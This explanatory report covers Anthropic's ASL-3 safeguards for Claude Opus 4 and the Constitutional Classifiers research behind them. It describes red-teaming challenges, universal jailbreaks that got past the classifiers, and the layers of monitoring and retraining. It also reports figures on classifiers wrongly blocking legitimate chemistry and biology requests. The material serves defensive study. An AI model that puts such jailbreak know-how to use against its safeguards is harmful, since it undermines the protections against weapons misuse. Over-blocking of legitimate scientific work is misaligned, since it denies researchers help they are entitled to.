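# Mrinank Sharma's classifier research and Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment safeguards for Claude Opus 4

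## Why did Anthropic activate ASL-3 protections before it knew they were needed?

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable language model at the time, under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It was the first Claude model to have them. The central safeguard against misuse was Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with certain weapons. The classifiers were based on research by Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, led by Mrinank Sharma. On the day of the release, Anthropic announced that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 required the ASL-3 protections.

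The levels are part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy that ties the protections on a model to the dangerous capabilities it may have. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and has revised it several times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect eight days before Opus 4 came out. It commits Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk at an acceptable level. Billy Perrigo pointed out in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic judges its own compliance and faces no external penalty for a breach apart from possible damage to its reputation.

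Before Opus 4, Anthropic had released all its models under ASL-2. At that level, it trains models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and defends them against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is meant to protect against more sophisticated non-state attackers. Its Deployment Standard covers misuse by users and requires safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. Its Security Standard covers theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without safeguards.

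In this case, the threshold that calls for ASL-3 is CBRN-3. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic science background, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic measures that help against what the same people could have done with the tools available in 2023. Its main concern is biological weapons that could cause a pandemic. Making such a weapon is a long process with many steps that can fail, so Anthropic's tests give more weight to whether a model can guide someone through extended work than to whether it will provide a single fact.

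Under the RSP, Anthropic must move a model to the higher level if the model reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), in which the company argues that its safeguards meet the standard, likewise covers models that have crossed the CBRN-3 threshold and models for which Anthropic has not ruled this out.

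### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) traces the decision to the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had judged that model far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to release it under ASL-2. But it had also seen some improvement on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for real biological weapons work, and it expected future models to soon approach or cross the threshold.

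After that launch, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next top model in advance, whether or not it had shown by then that the model needed them. It said it wanted to be ready before the protections became compulsory and to start early on the several rounds of refinement it expected to need. Being unprepared also carried a commercial risk. Under the RSP, a company that lacks the required safeguards cannot release its model, and it may lose customers while it catches up. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo earlier that month that the company did not want to affect customers and was trying to be "proactively prepared".

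In testing, Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some CBRN proxy tasks, and several outside testers reported that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, though it did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level up. It kept open the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further study showed that the baseline protections were enough.

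Anthropic called the activation precautionary and provisional, and presented it as using a higher standard than it was sure it needed. That is a fair description of the early decision to build the safeguards, but it fits the release less well. Once Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, its own rules did not allow it to release the model under ASL-2. Without ASL-3 protections, it would have had to hold the model back until the evaluations were finished, and Anthropic observed that these take longer as models approach a threshold. Because the classifiers were ready, Anthropic could release the model without waiting for those results.

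### What the tests found

Anthropic sorts its evaluations into two kinds. Rule-out evaluations are meant to show that a model falls below a threshold, since a model that fails an easy enough test cannot have the dangerous capability. Rule-in evaluations are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, which is much harder and usually involves trials with human participants. Most of the tests on Opus 4 were rule-out evaluations. Opus 4 did too well for Anthropic to rule out the dangerous capability, but its results did not show that it had the capability.

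The most informative experiment measured uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than with other tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety document for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, describes the design. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited them through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. A control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a Claude model with extended reasoning, research tools and no safeguards. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

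The control group scored an average of 25% (± 13 points), compared with 42% (± 11) for participants with Sonnet 4 and 63% (± 13) for those with Opus 4. Anthropic reported this as an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more (or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8) would create significant additional risk.

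Opus 4 therefore fell below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered the result close enough that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. The arithmetic supports this caution, because averages from such small groups are imprecise. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the same performance with Opus 4 would have given an uplift of nearly 2.9 times. No model could have reached the upper threshold of five times in this trial, because even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4 times over a control score of 25%.

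Other evidence suggests the protections may not have been needed. Every participant, with or without a model, made at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to make the plan fail. A written plan is also weak evidence that someone could produce a weapon, because a real attempt also depends on materials, persistence and hands-on laboratory skill. Anthropic acknowledged this but said it had kept similar uplift thresholds to be conservative.

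Results on the other biological tests were mixed. The table shows the tests for which Anthropic published both a threshold and scores for the new models. Each model had five attempts on the two virology tasks.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial, written plans | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more significant risk | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
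| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | lower than both | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | lower than both | 63.5% | 72% |
| Bioweapons knowledge, 33 questions | Expert level or better on more than 80% (27 questions) | 18 | 17 | 17 |

Anthropic's concern came mostly from the virology tasks, in which a model works through a complex process on its own with software tools. Opus 4 exceeded the threshold for ruling in ASL-3 on one of them. It did no better than its predecessor on the knowledge questions, although Anthropic considered the grading of that test unreliable. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many actors. The case for ASL-3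 was based entirely on biology. Anthropic ran no chemical, nuclear or radiological evaluations itself and relied on government partners for those.

Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2 because its gains were smaller. Its uplift was close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the Deloitte testers found that the two models performed similarly. However, Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both virology tasks, which put it in the middle range where Anthropic's scheme calls for more evaluation. The uplift trial had also used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the final one. Anthropic planned further analysis but did not expect it to change the outcome. For both models, Anthropic made an overall judgment rather than relying on thresholds alone. Its Frontier Red Team wrote up the capabilities, a separate internal team criticized the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible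 Scaling Officer made the decision.

Kaplan's account in TIME was more alarming. He told Perrigo that someone could try to synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that Anthropic's modeling suggested this might be possible. His description of what the company knew was close to the *System Card*'s. He said Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out". He described the danger as a novice terrorist, like the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, gaining a far more destructive weapon than he could otherwise have made. He said even a small probability weighed heavily with the company because most terrorist methods might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID had killed millions.

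### Praise, and a charge of a broken promise

Zvi Mowshowitz approved of the decision in *Claude 4 You*, a long review of the release in his AI newsletter. He argued that a company that might need ASL-3 soon needs it now, because what matters is whether it can rule out the danger. Any competent risk manager who doesn't know whether there is a danger, he wrote, assumes there is one until he learns otherwise. He thought it likely that Anthropic would find ASL-3 unnecessary for the time being and move Opus 4 back to ASL-2. He said this would mean the system was working as designed, since an organization that never overshoots on security is not doing enough. However, he had doubts about how robust the safeguards were, and he objected to a change that Anthropic had made to the security standard days before the release.

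In the 2023 version of the RSP, Anthropic had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the company had abandoned this promise. His article in Obsolete, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, appeared on the day of the launch and said that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. The worry behind the original commitment was that a company might build a model before working out the precautions it needs.

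An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed the levels to refer to sets of safeguards. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could alter its commitments at any time, saying that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any change and the board must approve it, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. After publication, the company added that its current RSP does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to ASL-4, which Anthropic was to have ready before it trained an ASL-3 model. He found the change discussed in a marked-up PDF linked from the policy's web page but not in the page's main list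 of revisions, and he asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny.

Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had described the capability it was looking for, the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state program, and it tested Opus 4 for that capability before ruling out ASL-4. It also called its work on those threat models preliminary. Anthropic later conceded the point about the safeguards ASL-4 would require. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post explaining the next rewrite, it wrote that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and higher levels "largely undefined". The 2023 promise had lapsed, and a March 2025 revision replaced it with a weaker commitment to reevaluate capability thresholds whenever Anthropic upgraded to a new set of safeguards.

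### The question of need since 2025

Mowshowitz's forecast did not come true. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had been improving the ASL-3 safeguards ever since it activated them. Neither that post nor the RSP's public revision history, last updated in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), contains a verdict on Opus 4. In the post, Anthropic explained why such verdicts are hard to reach. It had found preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the biological tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high.

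The main weakness of the 2025 uplift trial was that participants only had to write a plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) addresses this with a randomized controlled trial that tested what novices could do in a laboratory. The researchers describe it as the largest public one on how language models affect novices in dual-use synthetic biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or lasted only a short time. The researchers registered their design in advance, fixed the statistical plan before they learned who had been in which group, and had the results judged independently.

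Anthropic, which supported the study, called the results ambiguous. It also noted that more powerful models are available by the time such a study is finished, a problem that will affect any later trial too. The models in this study dated from mid-2025, roughly the generation of Opus 4, so even a clear result would have been little evidence about the models on sale when the paper came out.

This ambiguity was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the RSP in February 2026. It argued that a company unsure about its own model makes a weak case for asking rivals and governments to act. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that it could not meet alone. The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.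 Anthropic had promised under the old policy to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did, but it now says it cannot commit unilaterally to the industry-wide recommendations. Holden Karnofsky defended the rewrite in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He acknowledged that it moves away from "hard commitments", but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always said it might do so if other developers did not follow similar rules.

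For weapons of known types, the new threshold closely resembles the old one. It covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic has committed to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections for this threshold, with classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. The protections were a provisional measure for one model and are now a standing plan, so it matters much less whether Opus 4 itself ever reached the threshold.

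The dispute is now about a higher threshold, for new types of weapons. In February 2026, that threshold covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, with weapons potentially far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic revised it in May 2026, saying that the new wording would better track the threat it had in mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's August 2026 risk assessment, Zvi objected that the new wording is narrower because it considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways it might help.

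Anthropic now calls this threshold CB-2, and it concluded before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model does not reach it. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, that conclusion depends mostly on red-teaming. Experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model and found that its strategic judgment, its ideas and the calibration of its technical advice were weak.

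## How did the research of Sharma's team become the deployed safeguard?

Anthropic developed the classifiers on Opus 4 from a research paper it had published about four months before the model's release. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explained how to train such classifiers and reported the first large tests. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it cited the paper as the basis of the new safeguard and referred readers to it for details.

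Sharma is the paper's first and corresponding author. Seven of its more than 40 authors, including Sharma, are credited as equal contributors. He and Ethan Perez are both listed as advisers, and Perez supervised the first stages of the project before Sharma took over. Sharma worked on the experiments, the evaluations and the automated attacks, but colleagues led much of the work of building the system. Meg Tong, Jerry Wei, Scott Goodfriend and others built the pipelines that generate training examples. Wei and five colleagues led the training of the classifiers, and Raj Agarwal, Rob Gilson and Alex Silverstein implemented the classifier that checks answers as the model writes them.

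After the paper came out, Anthropic introduced the Safeguards Research Team, made up of Sharma and nine others, eight of whom had co-written the paper. The team was to work closely with a larger Safeguards organization, which builds deployment infrastructure and maintains the rules for users. A later recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, credits "Safeguards" with the classifiers that run on every Opus conversation. People outside Sharma's research team therefore also worked on the deployed system.

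Sharma described this work briefly in his farewell letter when he left Anthropic on 9 February 2026. Hawley (2026) reprinted the letter in *A 'World in Peril'*. Sharma wrote that he was glad to have contributed to defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and to "actually putting those defences into production". He did not name ASL-3 or Opus 4, but the description fits, since the Opus 4 classifiers covered only biological weapons at launch. He also mentioned writing one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its deployment safeguards is an argument of this kind, but it lists no authors, and Sharma did not say which document he meant.

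### How the classifiers work

Users can get around a model's refusal training with a jailbreak, a prompting method that draws out answers its safeguards should block. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain. Occasional or vague answers would be of little use to a novice, who could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers first tried training the model itself on attacks that had succeeded. In early experiments, the lessons did not carry over reliably from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to computer code, so the researchers turned to separate classifiers.

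The process begins with a constitution, a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a constitution that permits recipes for mustard but prohibits recipes for mustard gas. The full list for chemical weapons permits ordinary chemistry, from baking to wastewater treatment. It also places some harmful subjects, such as counterfeiting money, outside the classifiers' scope because they are unrelated to chemical weapons. For Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses into three groups: those that were prohibited, those that were clearly permitted, and those that could be legitimate but were related to the threats it had in mind.

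The permitted content on the list matters as much as the prohibited content. Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples of permitted content to the classifiers' training data improved robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because the researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it blocks no more than a fixed share of harmless requests. A classifier that flags school chemistry as weapons chemistry needs a looser threshold to stay within that limit, which lets more attacks through.

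The researchers generate synthetic examples from the constitution. They use a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals, to write questions in every category and then both harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out any refusals. The researchers then create more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless text from contractors, not from users' conversations.

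This method lets Anthropic cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples, without collecting data by hand. The same examples can train other kinds of safeguard, such as linear probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity as input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor system, which combines such probes with external classifiers.

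The classifiers are language models trained further on these examples. For the chemical-weapons version, the researchers started from a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, that had not yet been trained to be helpful or to refuse. Copies with that training did worse, probably because it had already given them their own standard of what counts as harmful. The specialized Haiku classifiers were more robust than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with written instructions.

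One classifier checks the prompt. It processes the entire input inside a template that describes the task, and classifies it by predicting the next word. It is partly meant to catch prompts written to defeat the check on the answer.

As the model writes, the output classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. This lets users read an answer as it appears, without waiting for a check at the end. In the researchers' tests, a classifier that predicts a verdict in words was somewhat more accurate here too, but they chose the token-by-token version because it was simpler to run on a live answer.

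During training, the classifier's estimate after token *t* combines its current score *s*(*t*) with the highest score it has given so far:

*p*(*t*) = (1 − ω) · *s*(*t*) + ω · max[*s*(1), …, *s*(*t*)]

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. While ω is 0, the classifier learns from every token, which keeps training stable. Once it reaches 1, the estimate cannot fall, which matches real use, because the system cannot resume an answer after stopping it. Training penalizes, at every token, the gap between *p*(*t*) and the correct label for the whole answer. It also includes standard next-word prediction, to keep the classifier from fitting its examples too narrowly.

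This kind of check could still stop an answer only after the user has seen something dangerous. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They cut off each answer where the output classifier would have stopped it and found that 117 of the visible fragments, or 1.17% of all attempts, were already harmful.

They also measured what each layer adds, using a sample of prompts from human attackers. An attack counted as a success if it drew out at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give. Refusal training accounted for very little of the protection. The success rate was about 16% against the helpful-only model and 14% against the normal model with its refusal training, then fell to 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even the helpful-only model gave few useful answers, probably because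 many of the prompts no longer quite matched the original questions.

### From the prototype to Opus 4

Anthropic tested several versions of the system before the release of Opus 4, and they differed in size, strictness and subject.

| Version | Date | Underlying model | Weapons covered | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CBRN | 405 invited red-teamers, ten questions | No universal jailbreak |
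| Chemical-weapons version | February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku in the paper, not stated for the public challenge | Chemical | Public challenge, eight questions | 4 of the 339 people who passed the first question answered all eight, after about 50 hours on average |
| Release candidate for Opus 4 | May 2025 | Not named, but smaller than earlier classifiers | Biological | Automated tests and a bug bounty | Blocked 98.3% of earlier bounty attacks, against 93.1% for the earlier system; several jailbreaks found |

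Anthropic tested the prototype through red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard to find its weaknesses. It chose 405 participants from 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs such programs, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimated that these participants spent a combined 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is the cautious end of this estimate.

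The participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model's answers, although nine answered more than six at that standard. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. At the lower standard, four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest.

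One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to an error in the software that ran the classifiers and did not count it as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable in a test of the method, but an attacker could have exploited such a flaw, and the researchers recommended testing the surrounding software too.

Sharma and colleagues used a simple model of a weapons project to show why partial answers might matter less than they seem. The project has 50 steps, and all of them must succeed. They assumed a 95% chance of success at each step with an unguarded model. They assumed the safeguards would leave a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer and a 40% chance of one with half the detail, which would cut the chance of success at that step to 50%. The chance of finishing all 50 steps fell by a factor of about 100,000. They called the calculation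 illustrative. It treats the steps as independent, but a real novice could often recover from a bad answer by asking again.

The prototype also blocked far too many ordinary requests for Anthropic to deploy it. The researchers tried to make the chemical-weapons version practical by using a longer list of permitted content, more training data and the smaller Haiku model. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, this version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

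From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic then invited the public to attack a more practical version of the prototype, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against chemical-weapons questions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. The paper's finding that no one had discovered a universal jailbreak was true of the prototype but not of this version.

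According to Anthropic, each of the four successful attackers needed at least 33 hours. After answering seven questions, they still spent at least three more hours on the eighth, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader. A real attacker would have no grader and would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, which made the attackers' task easier than it would be against a system under active repair. The 339 participants include only people who passed the first question, so the success rate among everyone who tried was lower than 4 in 339.

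Anthropic argued that jailbreaks also make the answers worse. Averaged over the eight questions, the successful answers earned about 70% of the points that the helpful-only model earned for technical detail. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, which weakens this evidence, as Anthropic acknowledged. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the helpful-only model's, with 4.8 points against 4.4.

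A small trial tested the claim more directly. Anthropic gave 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that ran an expert's jailbreak for them. Technical problems delayed the last group, so Anthropic gave it an extra day. Its plans were still not statistically significantly better than the internet group's, while the helpful-only group did significantly better than both. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be equally unhelpful.

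For Opus 4, Anthropic limited the classifiers to biological weapons and said it was considering some other CBRN threats. It tested the release candidate mostly with automated evaluations, some of which tested whether the classifiers recognize the right subjects. The classifiers blocked either the question or the model's answer in 64.6% of cases on WMDP, a benchmark of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and in 72.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Anthropic had not expected 100% on either benchmark. Both leave out the questions most directly tied to weapons, because publishing them would be dangerous, and a perfect score would have meant blocking material the classifiers are supposed to let through. The classifiers blocked all the material from Anthropic's own trial about planning an attack.

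Anthropic also tested robustness to jailbreaks. It applied known techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, which produced about 10,000 prompts, and the release candidate blocked 99.7% of them. When Anthropic replayed attacks from the earlier bug bounty, the release candidate blocked 98.3% and the earlier system 93.1%, so the new classifiers let through about a quarter as many. But those attacks targeted an early version, and someone trying to misuse Opus 4 could adapt to the new classifiers.

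There is less evidence from human attackers for this version. Before the launch, Anthropic ran another bounty with HackerOne, using the ASL-3 classifiers to guard Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This and other red-teaming found several jailbreaks that could extract relevant information. Anthropic reported that the information was usually much worse than an unguarded model would give, and that it had found effective fixes. It did not publish the number of participants or hours, though it had done so for the two earlier tests.

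The earlier results cannot simply replace the missing ones either. Anthropic cautioned that the production classifiers might be less robust than those in the earlier red-teaming, because they are smaller and it tuned them to block fewer legitimate requests. The original research by Sharma and colleagues supports this caution. When they trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones were consistently harder to get past. They also found that more data and more varied examples improve robustness, so better training may have made up for the smaller size. The automated scores suggest that it did for known attacks, but they cannot show whether it did for new ones, or whether questions about biology are as hard to jailbreak as questions about chemistry.

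### The layers around the classifiers

Anthropic expected some attacks to get past the classifiers, so it added ways to find and fix failures. Offline monitors review conversations afterward, so they have time to use more computing power and judge more accurately than the live classifiers, but they cannot stop an answer from reaching the user. Anthropic uses them to track how often attacks get past the live classifiers and how often the classifiers block harmless requests.

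The bug bounty, which continued after the launch, pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how well and how widely it works. Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needs 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour. It planned to compare its rewards with the prices paid for jailbreaks elsewhere, because a higher price on the black market would undermine the program. Anthropic can also use the bounty to test whether its monitoring detects people it already knows are attacking the system.

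Outside companies search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. They also look for stolen access keys, particularly those of vetted customers whom Anthropic exempts from the classifiers.

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can retrain the classifiers on many variations of the attack written by a language model. This method draws on *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper by Alwin Peng, Sharma and others. To test it, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming into two halves by date. It trained a classifier on variations of the older half and tested it on the newer half, where the attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

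Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The retrained classifier also blocked somewhat more harmless biology questions. Since both halves of the data came from the same red-teaming program, the test mainly measures how well Anthropic can respond to attacks that resemble ones it has seen. Anthropic found that retraining helped less against unfamiliar kinds of attack, and it expected some of those to require entirely new defences, which could take weeks or months to build.

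## How many legitimate requests did the classifiers block, and what did they cost to run?

The chemical-weapons version of Constitutional Classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model (the inference overhead). These usually quoted figures come from the January 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues. Anthropic put different classifiers on Opus 4 and gave no figures for added refusals or running costs when it released the model.

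### What the research figures measured

Sharma and colleagues counted refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. In a sample of that size, an increase of 0.38 percentage points is 19 conversations. Their chart shows 95% confidence intervals without giving the numbers, but the standard formula they used puts the increase between about 0.21 and 0.55 percentage points.

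The low rate was also partly a choice, because the researchers set the thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible within fixed limits on false positives (legitimate requests that the safeguards block). They allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. Looser limits would have let the classifiers block more attacks but also more legitimate requests, so a refusal rate is hard to interpret without the robustness achieved at the same setting.

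The prototype that withstood 405 invited red-teamers refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version for all CBRN weapons lowered false positives to about 1.74%, still more than four times the rate for the version that covered only chemical weapons. The researchers built the CBRN and chemical-only versions with the same method but different constitutions, so part of the gap probably comes from the wider range of subjects. If so, Anthropic's decision to cover only biological weapons on Opus 4 would have spared many users mistaken refusals.

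The 23.7% overhead is an estimate based on prices. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 tokens of input and 607 tokens of output. They counted the tokens each classifier would process and priced them at what Anthropic charges developers for a model of that size. Because the input classifier processes the whole prompt, it accounts for about 97% of the text the two classifiers process. The overhead therefore depends mostly on how much cheaper the small input classifier is to run than the main model. The estimate also assumes that the system stores the classifiers' standing instructions instead of processing them again for each request.

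### What Anthropic disclosed about Opus 4

In its full report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic wrote that it had reduced false positives "significantly" between research and production and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It did not name the research system it was comparing against, and the claim would be much weaker if the starting rate was 44% rather than 0.38%. Anthropic said in its announcement that tests before production showed "only moderate compute overhead".

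The *System Card* for Opus 4 reports how often the model refused harmless requests, but only without the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic ran tens of thousands of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as how to store ammunition at home. Opus 4 refused 0.07% of them, compared with 0.45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For harmful requests, Anthropic also published results with the safeguards switched on, which raised the share of harmless responses from 98.43% to 98.76%. Mowshowitz noticed that the chart for harmless requests doesn't include a result with the safeguards on, and he wanted to know the number.

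That number would have been of limited use because the harmless prompts also covered subjects such as hate speech and human trafficking, which the classifiers were not trained to block. Even frequent errors on biology questions could have had little effect on the total. A refusal rate for biology questions would have been more useful. Anthropic could also have published an estimate from its offline monitoring after the launch.

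Outsiders made their own estimates of the computing cost. Mowshowitz guessed that it was on the order of 1%. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that carries his review, thought it was probably around 4% and possibly as high as 10%. The commenter started from the research system's overhead, rounded down to 20% of the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged developers $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4, five times its prices for Sonnet. If prices reflect computing costs and the classifiers stay the same size, the overhead falls to a fifth of 20%, or 4%. The commenter suspected that Opus 4 might cost only about twice as much to run as Sonnet, which gives 10%.

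The same reasoning gives 4.7% and 11.9% when starting from the unrounded 23.7%. But the production classifiers were smaller than the earlier ones, which would lower both results. An overhead of a few percent seems most likely, although this estimate relies on list prices, which also include whatever profit Anthropic makes on each model.

### Who bears the cost

The increase in refusals across all traffic can look negligible even when the classifiers often block biologists' legitimate requests, because most people never ask about anything close to a biological weapon. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 concerns advanced biology and that the classifiers wrongly block 20% of those. A sample of 5,000 conversations would then include one extra refusal, or 0.02%.

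Sharma and colleagues collected 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of them by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The classifiers also made more errors on harder questions. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science.

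The researchers attributed this gap to the classifiers' limited capabilities, which may be too weak in advanced chemistry to separate safe material from dangerous material. At the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors, which is a reason for concern about the smaller classifiers on Opus 4.

For biology, the nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's test of rapid retraining. Anthropic reported that the classifier's false positive rate on GPQA's biology questions rose from 17.9%, already more than one in six, to 21.5% after retraining. It thought the retrained classifier was probably blocking more general biology, and expected more harmless examples at an advanced level to help. Without them, each round of retraining could make the system less useful to biologists.

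These percentages are only indirect evidence of how often Opus 4 would block a scientist at work, because exam questions differ from the requests people make at work and Anthropic did not run the retraining test on the final Opus 4 system. But the release candidate also blocked most of the Virology Capabilities Test, even though that test leaves out the most dangerous questions. A virologist with similar questions about ordinary laboratory work could find Opus 4 hard to use.

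Users reported few false positives at launch, and those were mild. Mowshowitz asked on Twitter for real examples and received a few. He compared the first to joking about a bomb in an airport security line. The second occurred while someone was working through scientific documents, which he considered a potentially real problem. He had also triggered the classifiers once by asking about tests for dangerous capabilities, and he called the block an understandable mistake. He expected the safeguards to be only very slightly annoying and pointed out that a frustrated user could switch to Claude Sonnet 4 or a competitor's model.

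He did find these blocks worse than ordinary refusals in one way. When Claude itself declines a harmless request, a user can often get an answer by explaining the purpose, but in his experience this does not work with the ASL-3 classifiers. His examples come from the first days after the release and from people who follow an AI newsletter, so they are weak evidence of how the blocks affect working biologists.

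### Exemptions for vetted organizations

Anthropic exempts some customers from the classifiers to avoid blocking scientists' legitimate work. According to Anthropic, an organization must already have a relationship with the company and pass checks on its legitimacy, basic security and record of following the usage policy. Anthropic reviews applicants manually and grants exemptions to those with a legitimate business need.

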